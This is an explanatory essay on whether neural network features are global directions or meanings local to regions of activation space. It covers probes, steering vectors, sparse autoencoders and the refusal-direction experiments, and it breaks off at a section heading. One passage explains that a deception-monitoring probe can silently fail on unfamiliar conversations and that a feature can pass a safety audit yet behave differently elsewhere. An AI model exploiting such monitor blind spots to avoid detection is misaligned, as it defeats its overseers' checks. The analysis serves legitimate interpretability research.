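# Whether neural network features are global directions or meanings local to a region

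## Directions, regions and the two views

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Much of the field assumes that each concept a network represents has its own direction in the space of those numbers, and that the direction means the same thing wherever it appears. For example, a direction that represents French text in news articles should also represent French text in recipes and code comments. The rival view is that a direction has its meaning only within a certain part of the space, or only for certain kinds of input, and may mean something different, or nothing, elsewhere.

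### Basic terms

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. A token's list at a given layer is called an *activation*. In GPT2, an early OpenAI language model, the list has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional *activation space*. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in this space, such as the text being in French.

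Most current language models are transformers, and researchers usually examine activations from a transformer's *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added to it. Each layer takes a linear function of the sum as its input and adds its output back. If layer 3 adds a vector that marks a token as part of a person's name, layer 20 can use that mark unless a layer in between subtracts it. Rotating the whole space, along with all the weights that read from or write to it, would not change the model's behavior. No individual number in the vector is therefore special, so researchers look for meaning in directions instead.

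The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (2, 1) and (3, −1), it is 6 − 1 = 5. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

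A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. A linear probe for French takes the dot product of each activation with a learned vector and classifies the activation as French if the result exceeds a threshold. Researchers often evaluate probes by *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. At an AUROC of 0.9, a random French passage scores higher than a random English one 90% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and at 0.1 the probe separates the two languages well but usually gives the English passage the higher score.

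Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a *steering vector* to its activations while it runs, for instance to turn a story from gloomy to cheerful. One common way to compute the vector is to subtract the average activation on gloomy texts from the average on cheerful ones.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its learned units are also called features, and researchers label them from the inputs that activate them most. The best-known is a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and others found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, it activates on mentions of the bridge in different languages and on images of it. When the researchers set the feature to ten times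 its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the vectors that a language model had learned for single words, and found that each relationship between words had a characteristic offset. For example, subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "Queen". On this account, the offset from male to female is the same whether the starting word is "king" or "uncle".

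That is already a claim about global directions, but it soon proved less consistent than the example suggests. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this type but under 30% on a larger benchmark, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Part of the problem was the standard test, which Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) judged flawed in *Analogies minus analogy test*. With better measures, they still found regularities in several sets of word vectors. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) dropped the assumption that offsets are parallel. The offsets looked diverse, but it was enough to assume that a flat boundary separates the words on one side of a relation from those on the other. A single direction could then separate singular nouns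 from plurals, for example, even if no single offset turned every singular into its plural.

In 2022, Elhage and others at Anthropic popularised the term "linear representation hypothesis" for the existing claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. The evidence came from studies of individual concepts. Their survey includes Tigges and others on the sentiment of movie reviews in GPT2 and Pythia models, and Nguyen and Leng on truthfulness and honesty in three sizes of Llama 2. Many of the papers in the survey assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify using probes, steering vectors or SAEs.

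It is less clear exactly what they are assuming. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and asks what it means. In a 2024 post on the "strong feature hypothesis", Smith distinguished a weak form from a strong one, a distinction Lee and colleagues adopt. In the weak form, networks represent *some* features as directions, and Smith thought the evidence for this was good. In the strong form, they represent *all* features that way. Smith criticized the strong form combined with the further assumption that each direction has one meaning a person can state without looking at the rest of the network.

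Smith doubted both parts. First, a network may act on knowledge that it stores nowhere explicitly. A chess program, for example, can prefer one move to another because of a very deep search, without storing a reason for the preference. Second, Smith argued that a feature's meaning is how the network uses it, and that there is no particular reason to expect that use to stay the same everywhere. In small language models, Smith had seen SAE features that appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural within one grammatical task. Over the whole dataset, the inputs that most strongly activated many of these features suggested a more specific meaning.

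The survey also lists concrete counterexamples to the strong form. Csordás and others found a recurrent network that stores token position in concentric layers, like an onion, and Engels and others found language models that place the days of the week around a circle. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah responded to the circle example by conceding that the original statement had combined two ideas. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, so that two features present together add their vectors and a more intense feature has a longer vector. Olah thought only the second was worth defending. A circle can satisfy it, since each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin and each ray keeps "a fixed semantic meaning". *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) goes further in defending the hypothesis, showing that such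 circles can emerge when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features.

This dispute about dimensions does not settle whether a feature's meaning is local. A two-dimensional feature could lie in the same plane in every context, while a one-dimensional feature could lie along different directions in different contexts.

### The two views, stated exactly

An exact statement needs a way to change one concept and nothing else. Call two inputs a *counterfactual pair* if they differ only in the concept of interest: the same carpet clean and dirty, or the same sentence with "he" and with "she". Write φ(x) for the activation on input x. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, count a concept as linear if, for any two of its values, there is one fixed vector v such that every counterfactual pair (x, x′) going from the first value to the second satisfies

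φ(x′) − φ(x) = αv

for some number α, which may vary from pair to pair. This is the global view applied to one concept. Change the concept alone, and the activation always moves along the same line. A stricter version sets α to 1, so that it also moves the same distance.

Read literally, the condition allows α to be negative, so a change from clean to dirty could move activations forward along a direction for carpets and backward for kitchens, and still count as linear. For a direction to keep its meaning, α must be positive. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) allows only positive multiples. The measure that Sonthalia and colleagues use in practice, an average of cosine similarities, also penalises reversals.

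The local view starts by dividing the inputs into parts, such as carpets, kitchens and swimming pools. A concept is *locally linear* with respect to that division if the condition holds inside each part, even if the vector for carpets is unlike the vector for kitchens. When each part has a consistent vector but the vectors differ between parts, Sonthalia and colleagues call this fragmented linearity, and they report it in many image models. Global linearity is the special case in which the division has a single part.

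If the inputs are divided so finely that each part contains only one counterfactual pair, every concept has a single direction within each part, because one pair gives only one difference. So a local claim is meaningful only if the parts are reasonably large and someone can say in advance what distinguishes them. The global claim has a weakness too, because nobody tests every possible input. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for which each claim of linearity holds.

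Colour is a case where a local rule seems natural. Hues form a circle, so the direction that means "a little further round" is different at each hue. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) divided the circle into 40° segments and used pairs of activations to estimate a separate rule for each segment. These rules fitted about ten times more tightly than the best rule for the whole circle.

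A meaning that looks local sometimes turns out to be global under a better description. Nanda and others trained probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. According to the survey, linear probes for black against white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99% at the fourth layer. Because the players alternate, a direction that means "mine" on every turn matches black on one turn and white on the next.

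### Regions and strata

A *region* is a part of activation space, usually the part that one kind of input occupies. For example, photographs might fill one cloud of points and drawings another. A *stratum* is one of the smooth pieces that make up a stratified space, and these pieces may differ in dimension. A sheet of paper with a thread glued to its edge is a stratified space. One can move in two independent ways on the sheet but only one on the thread, and neither description fits at the join. The instruction "go north" makes sense anywhere on the sheet, but not on a thread that runs east.

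Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, found that local dimension varies among the vectors GPT2 assigns to tokens before its first layer. They counted how many other tokens lie within a given distance of each token. This count grows in proportion to the distance on a line and to the square of the distance on a surface, so its rate of growth gives the local dimension. The median dimension was about 16 for tokens containing a digit and 498 for the rest. A later statistical test by Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, detects places where the space is not smooth and gently curved, but it cannot identify what structure is there instead.

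This kind of geometry makes it more plausible that directions have local meanings, but does not establish it. A direction might keep its meaning from one region to the next across a join, and a direction in a flat space might mean different things in different regions.

### Reading, change and effect

So far "the direction of a concept" has covered several different things. A made-up example pulls them apart. Suppose activations had just two numbers, and images of small and big objects produced these:

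| | Small | Big |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | (0, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Drawings | (0, −1) | (1, −4) |

The first number is 0 for every small object and 1 for every big one, so projecting onto (1, 0) gives the size exactly in both photographs and drawings. But going from small to big changes the activation by (1, 3) in photographs and by (1, −3) in drawings. These changes have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. Suppose the next layer passes on the first number only when the second is positive. Adding (1, 0) then changes the output for photographs but not for drawings. Size therefore has a global direction for reading it from the activation, but not for how the activation changes with size or how size affects the output.

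Each of these claims calls for its own kind of study:

| Claim | What has to hold everywhere | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading direction | The vector's dot product with an activation reports the concept | Train a probe on one kind of data and score it on another |
| Change direction | Changing the concept alone moves activations along the vector | Compare the differences between matched pairs from several settings |
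| Effect of a direction | Adding or removing the vector alters the output in the same way | Intervene on activations in many contexts and measure the output |

Park and colleagues make much the same distinctions, which they call measurement, subspace and intervention, and prove that under certain assumptions a suitable choice of geometry unifies the three. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why this agreement isn't automatic. If activation space is rescaled so that the first coordinate of every activation doubles, the first coordinate of the arrow between any two activations doubles too, but a probe's first weight must be halved to keep its readings the same. Because arrows and probes respond in opposite ways to the same change of units, treating them as one vector requires also choosing how to measure lengths and angles.

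Even when everything is linear, the best vector for reading a concept may differ from the one that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy". Their vectors overlap, so a measurement along the cat vector would also pick up some of "happy". A probe perpendicular to the happy vector avoids this and recovers "cat" exactly, though it points in a different direction from the cat vector.

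Published work sometimes runs these claims together. Arditi and others computed a vector for refusal, the behaviour of a model that declines a request. In one experiment they added the vector to activations at its full length. In another they removed the part of each activation that lay along the vector's line, an operation that the vector's length does not affect. Both interventions worked, and they reported the results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept the experiments but point out that the two rest on different assumptions about what the direction is. Lee and colleagues see a wider gap between showing that a feature is linearly readable, which is all a probe can do, and showing that the model uses it.

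Which claim matters in practice depends on the use. A developer who runs a deception probe alongside a deployed model needs a reading direction that stays accurate on conversations unlike the training data. If the reading reverses in some context, the monitor will clear cases it should flag. Whether adding the vector changes the model's behavior doesn't matter for this use. For steering, adding the vector must have a stable effect across contexts. A vector that makes a model more candid about history questions is of limited use if it has no effect, or the opposite effect, during a coding task.

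SAE labels are the most demanding case because people tend to read a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" as describing both what activates the unit and what the unit does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that a feature's effects on the output rarely reduce to one direction across contexts. This is a problem for a safety strategy Smith criticised, in which researchers list all of a model's features and check whether each one is safe. If a label holds only in the region researchers examined, a feature can pass the check and do something else outside that region.

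## What theory implies about fixed directions

The main theoretical reason to expect global directions is that a trained language model applies the same weights to every input. With some assumptions, this is enough to prove that features are global directions at the last layer. The argument is weaker earlier in the network, because a layer's response to a vector depends on what else is in the activation.

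### The case for global directions

Each neuron in a transformer layer takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own weight vector, which is the same for every token. Suppose a neuron in layer 20 responds to French. If French text always adds the same vector to the stream, the neuron's weights can align with that vector, and the neuron will respond to French in both news articles and recipes. If French adds one vector in news and an unrelated one in recipes, the weights have to align partly with both, or the layer needs two neurons. Elhage and others made this argument in 2022, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* quotes them. They say that a neuron in the next layer can "select" a linearly represented feature, so that the feature consistently excites or inhibits the neuron, and that the model could not do this in one step with a nonlinear representation.

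The residual stream strengthens the case for fixed directions. The final activation is x + g(x), where x is the activation at some middle layer and g(x) is everything the later layers add. Adding a vector v to x changes the final activation by v plus any change v causes in g(x). If v has little effect on g(x), the final activation changes by approximately v, whatever the text.

A model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions without reusing directions, because the directions don't have to be perpendicular if only a few features are present at a time. Suppose there are m features and at most k of them are active on any input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to give every feature one fixed vector that represents it and one fixed probe that recovers it with small error. For a fixed k, the number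 of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The same theory also suggests why networks might depart from this scheme. When k of m features are active at once, linear decoding needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and adding a threshold and an activation function, as in a neuron, barely lowers this minimum. A general nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear decoding, but only roughly doubles those needed for nonlinear decoding. A network can fit a great many global directions, but one short of dimensions would save space by giving them up.

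### A proof for the last layer

Park and colleagues turned the intuition into theorems about the last step of a language model. At that step the model has an activation λ for the text so far and a fixed vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The word's score, or logit, is the dot product λ·γ(y). The softmax function converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. That total cancels when two words are compared, which leaves

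log [P(queen)/P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The counterfactual pairs here are word pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Suppose every male-to-female difference, such as γ(queen) − γ(king), is a positive multiple of one vector γ̄. Then the log odds of "queen" over "king" equal αλ·γ̄, where α > 0 depends on the word pair but not on the text. So γ̄ is a reading direction that works for every text.

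A second definition uses pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". A vector λ̄ represents the concept if the activations of every such pair differ by a positive multiple of λ̄. This vector is a change direction, and it also works for steering. Adding cλ̄ to any activation λ changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by cα λ̄·γ̄, which does not depend on λ. The log odds of "King" over "king" do not change, because λ̄ is perpendicular to the vector for capitalisation.

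In general, γ̄ and λ̄ are different vectors. To connect them, Park and colleagues introduce a *causal inner product*, a replacement for the dot product under which any two concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. Sex and language can vary this way, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because a word cannot undergo both changes. With this inner product, the reading direction γ̄ determines the change direction λ̄. In the version they estimate, λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary.

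This takes several assumptions:

- The common vectors have to exist. Nothing in the softmax formula makes the step from "king" to "queen" parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
- There must be enough freely varying concepts to span the space, which for a model of GPT2's width means 768 of them.
- If someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its score on one such concept must be uncorrelated with its score on another.

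Even then, the assumptions leave one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and say that they have no principle for choosing their values.

The first assumption held up fairly well when they tested it on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of 27 concepts, the difference between the two words in a pair aligned better with the average difference for the other pairs than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. When they added increasing amounts of the male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" rose to the top of the list of next words and "king" dropped out of the top five. Most of the 27 concepts are word forms or translations, so the results are weaker evidence about concepts like honesty.

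The proof covers only the last activation and the word vectors. Park and colleagues say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where researchers usually place probes and steering vectors.

Even at the last layer, a vector with a constant effect on log odds can raise a word's probability in one text and lower it in another. If v is a small step, the log probability of a word y changes by v·γ(y), the change in the word's score, minus the average of v·γ over all words, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose v leaves the score of "king" unchanged and raises "queen" by 2 small units and "lady" by 3. In a text where "king" is almost certain, the average is near 0, so v makes "queen" more likely. Where "lady" is almost certain, the average is near 3, so v makes "queen" less likely.

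Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, found side effects of this kind in the model Gemma-3-4B. In one example, they steered the next word after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" from plain verbs such as "maintain" towards forms such as "maintains". During the steering, a fixed vector put a lot of probability on the unrelated word "to". They proposed recalculating the direction from the current probabilities at each step, which changed the probabilities of unrelated words less. A fixed vector can also work well, for instance when nearly all the probability is already on words like "maintain" that have a counterpart.

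### Why fixed weights do not fix effects

Now take an activation x at a middle layer, and let F(x) be whatever the rest of the network computes from it. For a small vector v,

F(x + v) ≈ F(x) + J(x)v.

Here J(x) is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of F at x. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as coordinate j of the activation increases. If F were linear, J would be the same matrix everywhere and v would always have the same effect. In a real network F is not linear, so to first order v has a global effect only if J(x)v is the same at every activation that inputs reach. Having the same weights everywhere does not ensure this.

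A network with two neurons is enough to show this. ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Let

y = ReLU(x₁ + 10x₂ − 5) − ReLU(x₁ − 10x₂ + 5).

At x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 2 to 3 raises y from 7 to 8. At x₂ = 0, the same step lowers y from −7 to −8. All the weights are fixed, and the direction (1, 0) reads x₁ perfectly in both cases. What differs is which neuron is on:

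| Part of the space | Neurons on | Formula for y | Effect of raising x₁ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1, x₁ between −5 and 5 | First | x₁ + 5 | +1 |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ between −5 and 5 | Second | −x₁ − 5 | −1 |
| x₂ = 0.5, x₁ above 0 | Both | 0 | 0 |

The effect also depends on how much x₁ increases. At x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 2 to 5 brings y to 10. Beyond x₁ = 5, the second neuron activates and y stays at 10.

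The Jacobian is (1, 10) in the first row of the table and (−1, 10) in the second. Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. The network's overall response is nearly the same in the two places, but one direction has opposite effects.

The example needs two neurons with opposite output weights, because a single ReLU neuron can block the effect of a change in its input but can't reverse it. The example is still partly consistent with the global view, since each neuron responds to one fixed direction and the context only determines which neurons are active.

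Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, built a general picture from this. In a network of ReLU neurons, the boundaries at which neurons turn on or off divide the space into flat-sided cells called polytopes. The same neurons are active throughout a cell, so the network reduces to a single linear map plus a constant there, and directions have fixed effects. In another cell the map is different, and they write that the same directions "might yield different interpretations".

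A large network has far too many cells for them to serve as useful regions. But neighbouring cells differ by only one neuron, so their maps are usually similar, and a direction may keep its effect across many of them. Black and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT2's fourth layer. They clustered activations by which neurons were on, and separately extracted a set of directions from the raw activations. These directions had largely consistent meanings, so the researchers concluded that some feature directions are coherent across all the cells (polytopes) of a layer. This fits their position that the view of features as directions needs modifying to allow for nonlinearity, but not replacing.

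The Jacobian also carries reading directions backwards through the network. Suppose a concept has one good reading direction β at the last layer, as Park and colleagues require. A small push v at a middle layer becomes J(x)v at the last layer, so it changes the reading by β·J(x)v, which equals (J(x)ᵀβ)·v. The direction that raises the concept's score fastest at the middle layer is therefore J(x)ᵀβ, which varies with x. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses J(x)ᵀβ to compute a separate steering direction for each text.

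### Normalisation and gates

Real transformers contain two more sources of the same dependence. The first is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block of a layer reads it. Leaving aside the learned multiplier, or gain, on each coordinate, the operation is n(x) = √d·x/‖x‖, where d is the number of dimensions and ‖x‖ is the length of x. To differentiate it, treat it as x times 1/‖x‖. The derivative of x is the identity matrix I, and the derivative of 1/‖x‖ is −xᵀ/‖x‖³. The product rule then gives

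J(x) = (√d/‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²).

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) derives the version for layer normalisation, which first subtracts the mean of the entries. This subtraction adds a factor that is the same for every input.

The formula does two things to a vector v. It removes the part of v that lies along x, and it divides what is left by the length of x. Take v = (1, 0) with d = 2:

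| Activation x | Approximate effect of adding v, per unit |
|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.18, −0.14) |
| (3, −4) | (0.18, 0.14) |
| (30, 40) | (0.018, −0.014) |

The effect on the second coordinate changes sign with the activation, and making the activation ten times as long makes every effect ten times smaller. The effect on the first coordinate is never negative. In general, normalisation alone can weaken a direction's effect on its own reading, even to zero, but cannot reverse it, because v·J(x)v is proportional to ‖v‖² − (v·x)²/‖x‖², which is never negative. Normalisation can, however, reverse the direction's effect on other readings.

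The second source is the gated neuron, which many current language models use. It multiplies two readings of the activation, u and φ(g), where φ is an activation function such as a smoothed ReLU. If w_u and w_g are the weight vectors for u and g, adding v changes the neuron's output by approximately

φ′(g)·u·(w_g·v) + φ(g)·(w_u·v),

as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) sets out for a whole layer. Suppose v affects only g, so that the second term vanishes, and g is large enough for φ to be rising. The output then goes up if u is positive and down if u is negative. One gated neuron is enough for a reversal. The same work places the normalisation derivative in front of this one, so the total effect depends on the activation twice within a single layer. It also notes that the error of the first-order formula grows with the square of the push. That matters for steering vectors, which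 are often long.

A single steering vector has to be a compromise between these local effects. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from fine-tuning by finding how a small weight update would shift the activations. The shift depends on the input, so the method uses the mean of the derivatives at a sample of activations, which is the fixed matrix with the smallest average squared distance from them. In the two-neuron example, a sample with half its points at x₂ = 1 and half at x₂ = 0 would give x₁ a mean effect of zero, although x₁ affects the output at every point.

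These arguments do not establish how much J(x)v varies for the concepts people care about. Wang and colleagues give some evidence for three verb endings in GPT2. They compared their text-specific directions with a fixed difference of averages, scaling both to produce the same change in the verb. The text-specific directions disturbed the other words less in 69% of cases, and the fixed vector's disturbance was typically 1.4 times as large. The gap is modest, and part of it may come from how the new method measures distance rather than from adapting to each text. For other concepts, several studies that Wang and colleagues cite report that steering effects vary by input and sometimes reverse.

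### One reading direction, several change directions

In the earlier example of photographs and drawings, size could be read along one direction in both, although it moved their activations in largely opposite directions. The same can happen across many regions at once. With two regions, suppose that adding the concept moves activations by e₁ in region A and by e₂ in region B, where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The two changes have a cosine similarity of 0, but the reading along w = e₁ + e₂ rises by exactly 1 in both regions, because w·e₁ = w·e₂ = 1.

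A probe also needs one threshold for both regions, so activations without the concept must score about the same in A and in B. Each region sets two conditions on w, one for the score without the concept and one for how much the concept raises it. A 768-dimensional w can normally satisfy these conditions for up to 384 regions, each with its own change direction. If 100 regions have perpendicular changes of equal length, the sum of the changes has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each of them, but the concept still raises the score along that sum by the same amount in every region.

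Researchers who train a probe on data from both regions could find w and conclude from the probe's success that the concept has one direction. If they train it only on A, they might find e₁, which doesn't detect the concept in B. If they use w to steer in region A, they add e₂ as well as e₁, although the concept changes only along e₁ there. The result depends on J(x)e₂, which the probe doesn't measure.

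The "cat" and "happy" example showed that the vector representing a feature can differ from the probe that reads it, even when everything is linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the two can be almost perpendicular. Take perpendicular vectors c₁, c₂, p and q of length 1. Represent feature 1 by c₁ + 3p and feature 2 by c₂ + 3p, and read them with the probes c₁ + 3q and c₂ + 3q. The probe for feature 1 has a dot product of 1 with feature 1's vector and 0 with feature 2's, so it reads feature 1 with no interference from feature 2. But each probe has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the vector of the feature it reads, while the two features' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Replacing 3 with a larger number moves the first similarity closer to 0 and the second closer to 1. Using nearly perpendicular vectors in place of c₁ and c₂ extends the construction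 to far more features than dimensions.

The lengths of a feature's representation and probe vectors limit how far their directions can differ. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, and the recovery error is at most ε, the cosine similarity between a feature's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². The vectors in the example above have length √10 and no error, so the bound is 0.1, which is exactly their cosine similarity. If the lengths were near 1 instead, the two vectors would have to nearly coincide. The lengths in a trained network have to be measured. SAEs already use separate encoder weights to read a feature and decoder weights to write it, and researchers have disagreed about which is the feature's "true" direction. On this account both are legitimate, and a low similarity between a probe and a steering vector is not in itself evidence for local meaning.

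### When a probe works on a random network

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, challenge the inference from probes more directly. They start from a classical result about random features. Suppose the input is an image of one object at position z, and each neuron computes cos(a·z + b) with random a and b. A weighted sum of enough such neurons can approximate any reasonably smooth function of z, including the object's horizontal position. A linear probe is a weighted sum, so with enough neurons it will recover the position even from an untrained network.

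Such a network has no single change direction for position. The derivative of cos(a·z + b) with respect to the horizontal coordinate is −a₁ sin(a·z + b), which depends on where the object is. Moving the object to the right shifts the activation in one direction when the object is on the left of the image and in another when it is in the middle. This is the e₁ and e₂ example with a continuous range of regions.

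They tested the argument on small networks that receive a point in a square through 256 random cosines. A probe recovered the point almost perfectly from an untrained network once the network had about 100 neurons. They then measured how much of the variation in activations could be predicted linearly from the point's coordinates. The share was about 20% for a large untrained network, and a plot showed that this network had bent the square into a saddle. It was 99% for a network trained to report the coordinates with a penalty on large weights, and 78% for one trained without the penalty, though the probe did equally well.

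Pretrained image models fall in between. On computer-drawn scenes of people and animals, a probe on the model DINOv3 explained 88% of the variation in their positions. A probe on an untrained copy explained 33%, or 66% with better tuning. Much of what looks like a learned representation therefore comes from the architecture. The positions explained 18% of the variation in DINOv3's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's.

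The reverse figure is ambiguous evidence about regions, because a network with one fixed change direction for each position could still score low if it also represented many other differences between scenes. A more relevant test used two drawing styles with the same layouts. Probes trained and tested on one style gave predictions that correlated 0.91 with the true positions. When the same probes were tested on the other style, the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.23 for the untrained copy. DINOv3's reading directions for position are therefore partly shared between the styles. The random-features argument shows that a probe's accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on cannot establish this, so the probe has to be tested on another kind.

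### Carrying a direction from one stratum to another

Saying that two regions share a direction assumes a way to carry a vector from one to the other. On a curved surface, the result can depend on the route. For example, if we start at the North Pole with an arrow pointing towards Greenwich and carry it down to the equator, a quarter of the way round and back up to the pole, without ever turning it relative to the surface, it returns rotated by 90°.

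Activation space avoids this problem because it is flat. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) treats it as a vector space with a single coordinate system, in which the arrow (1, 0, 0) is the same at every point and stays the same when carried around any loop. In that account, the metric, which measures how much a step matters to the task, varies from point to point. So there is no reason to expect a vector to keep its meaning when it is moved, even though the vector itself doesn't change.

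Data occupy only part of this flat space, and if that part is stratified, a direction that has meaning on one stratum can lose it on another. In the earlier example of a sheet of paper with a thread glued to its edge, if moving north on the sheet makes a text more formal and the thread runs east, all three claims about the direction fail on the thread. Every point on the thread has the same northward coordinate, so reading that coordinate can't distinguish between texts there. No two texts on the thread differ by a step north, so north isn't a change direction. Adding a northward vector moves a point off the thread to a place with no data. The network still produces an output there, since its formula applies to any vector, but training on real inputs never directly tested that output.

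The thread and the sheet are a metaphor, but straight steps seem to fit some real data poorly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares distances between activations with distances between the outputs they lead to. Straight-line distances between activations correlated well with output distances for days of the week (0.89), but only weakly for ages (0.36). Distances along the curve that the activations follow matched the output distances better. However, this curve bends within one smooth piece and is not a join between pieces of different dimension.

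A direction can also change its meaning when steps along it stay within the data. In the two-neuron example, suppose inputs lie only on the lines x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. A small step in the direction (1, 0) stays on the line where it starts, but it has opposite effects on the two lines.

Statistical tests for irregular shape have mostly examined the token vectors that enter the first layer. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any irregularities in these vectors persist into the output of a generic transformer, meaning one with almost any choice of weights. The main condition is that the token vectors fit inside a smooth space with less than half as many dimensions as the activations. There must also be enough output tokens to examine. The theorem describes shape and does not determine what any direction means near an irregular point.

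Some theorists would drop the flat way of carrying vectors between regions. Javidnia (2026), in *Semantic Sections*, defines a feature as a family of vectors, one for each region, which may look nothing alike. Maps learned from the data that neighbouring regions share link these vectors. If carrying a vector around every loop of regions returns it to its original line, the family counts as one global feature. If some loop rotates it off that line, the feature is coherent between neighbours but has no consistent global version. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) allows the maps to change the number of dimensions, so features can merge, split or disappear between regions.

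These definitions let a concept have the same meaning everywhere but a direction that varies by region, which neither of the simple views allows. They also require evidence that the maps between regions preserve meaning. Javidnia's loop test checks only whether the maps are consistent with one another, so a set of maps could pass it while matching formality in one region to politeness in the next. Testing whether a vector keeps its meaning requires probing or intervening in the region it is mapped to.

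## What one direction responds to in different data

A researcher can use a simple method to work out what a direction means: score many inputs on it and read the highest-scoring ones. If the top ten sentences all ask about songs, the researcher might label the direction "songs", much as with SAE features. The method can also test the global view, because if a direction has one meaning, its top sentences should have the same thing in common in any set of texts.

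### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran this check on BERT, an early transformer from Google. In questions from Quora, the sentences that scored highest on neuron 221 of the last layer were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In online novels, they described characters handling objects, such as taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

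The full study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages (from a question-answering dataset), a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT places a marker token at the start of each input, and the researchers used that token's last-layer activation to represent the sentence. A neuron is one of the 768 entries in that activation, so it corresponds to the direction along one axis of the space. The researchers also drew random directions for comparison.

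Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it held top-scoring sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set:

| Set of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 20 of 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Top for a random direction | 27 of 33 | 0 | 6 |
| Drawn at random | 4 of 29 | 14 | 11 |

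The patterns often changed with the corpus. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora, even after the researchers merged patterns that meant the same thing.

The result for random directions is more damaging to the method, because they looked as meaningful as neurons even though there is no reason to expect them to represent concepts in BERT. A clear pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

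### Why the lists look meaningful

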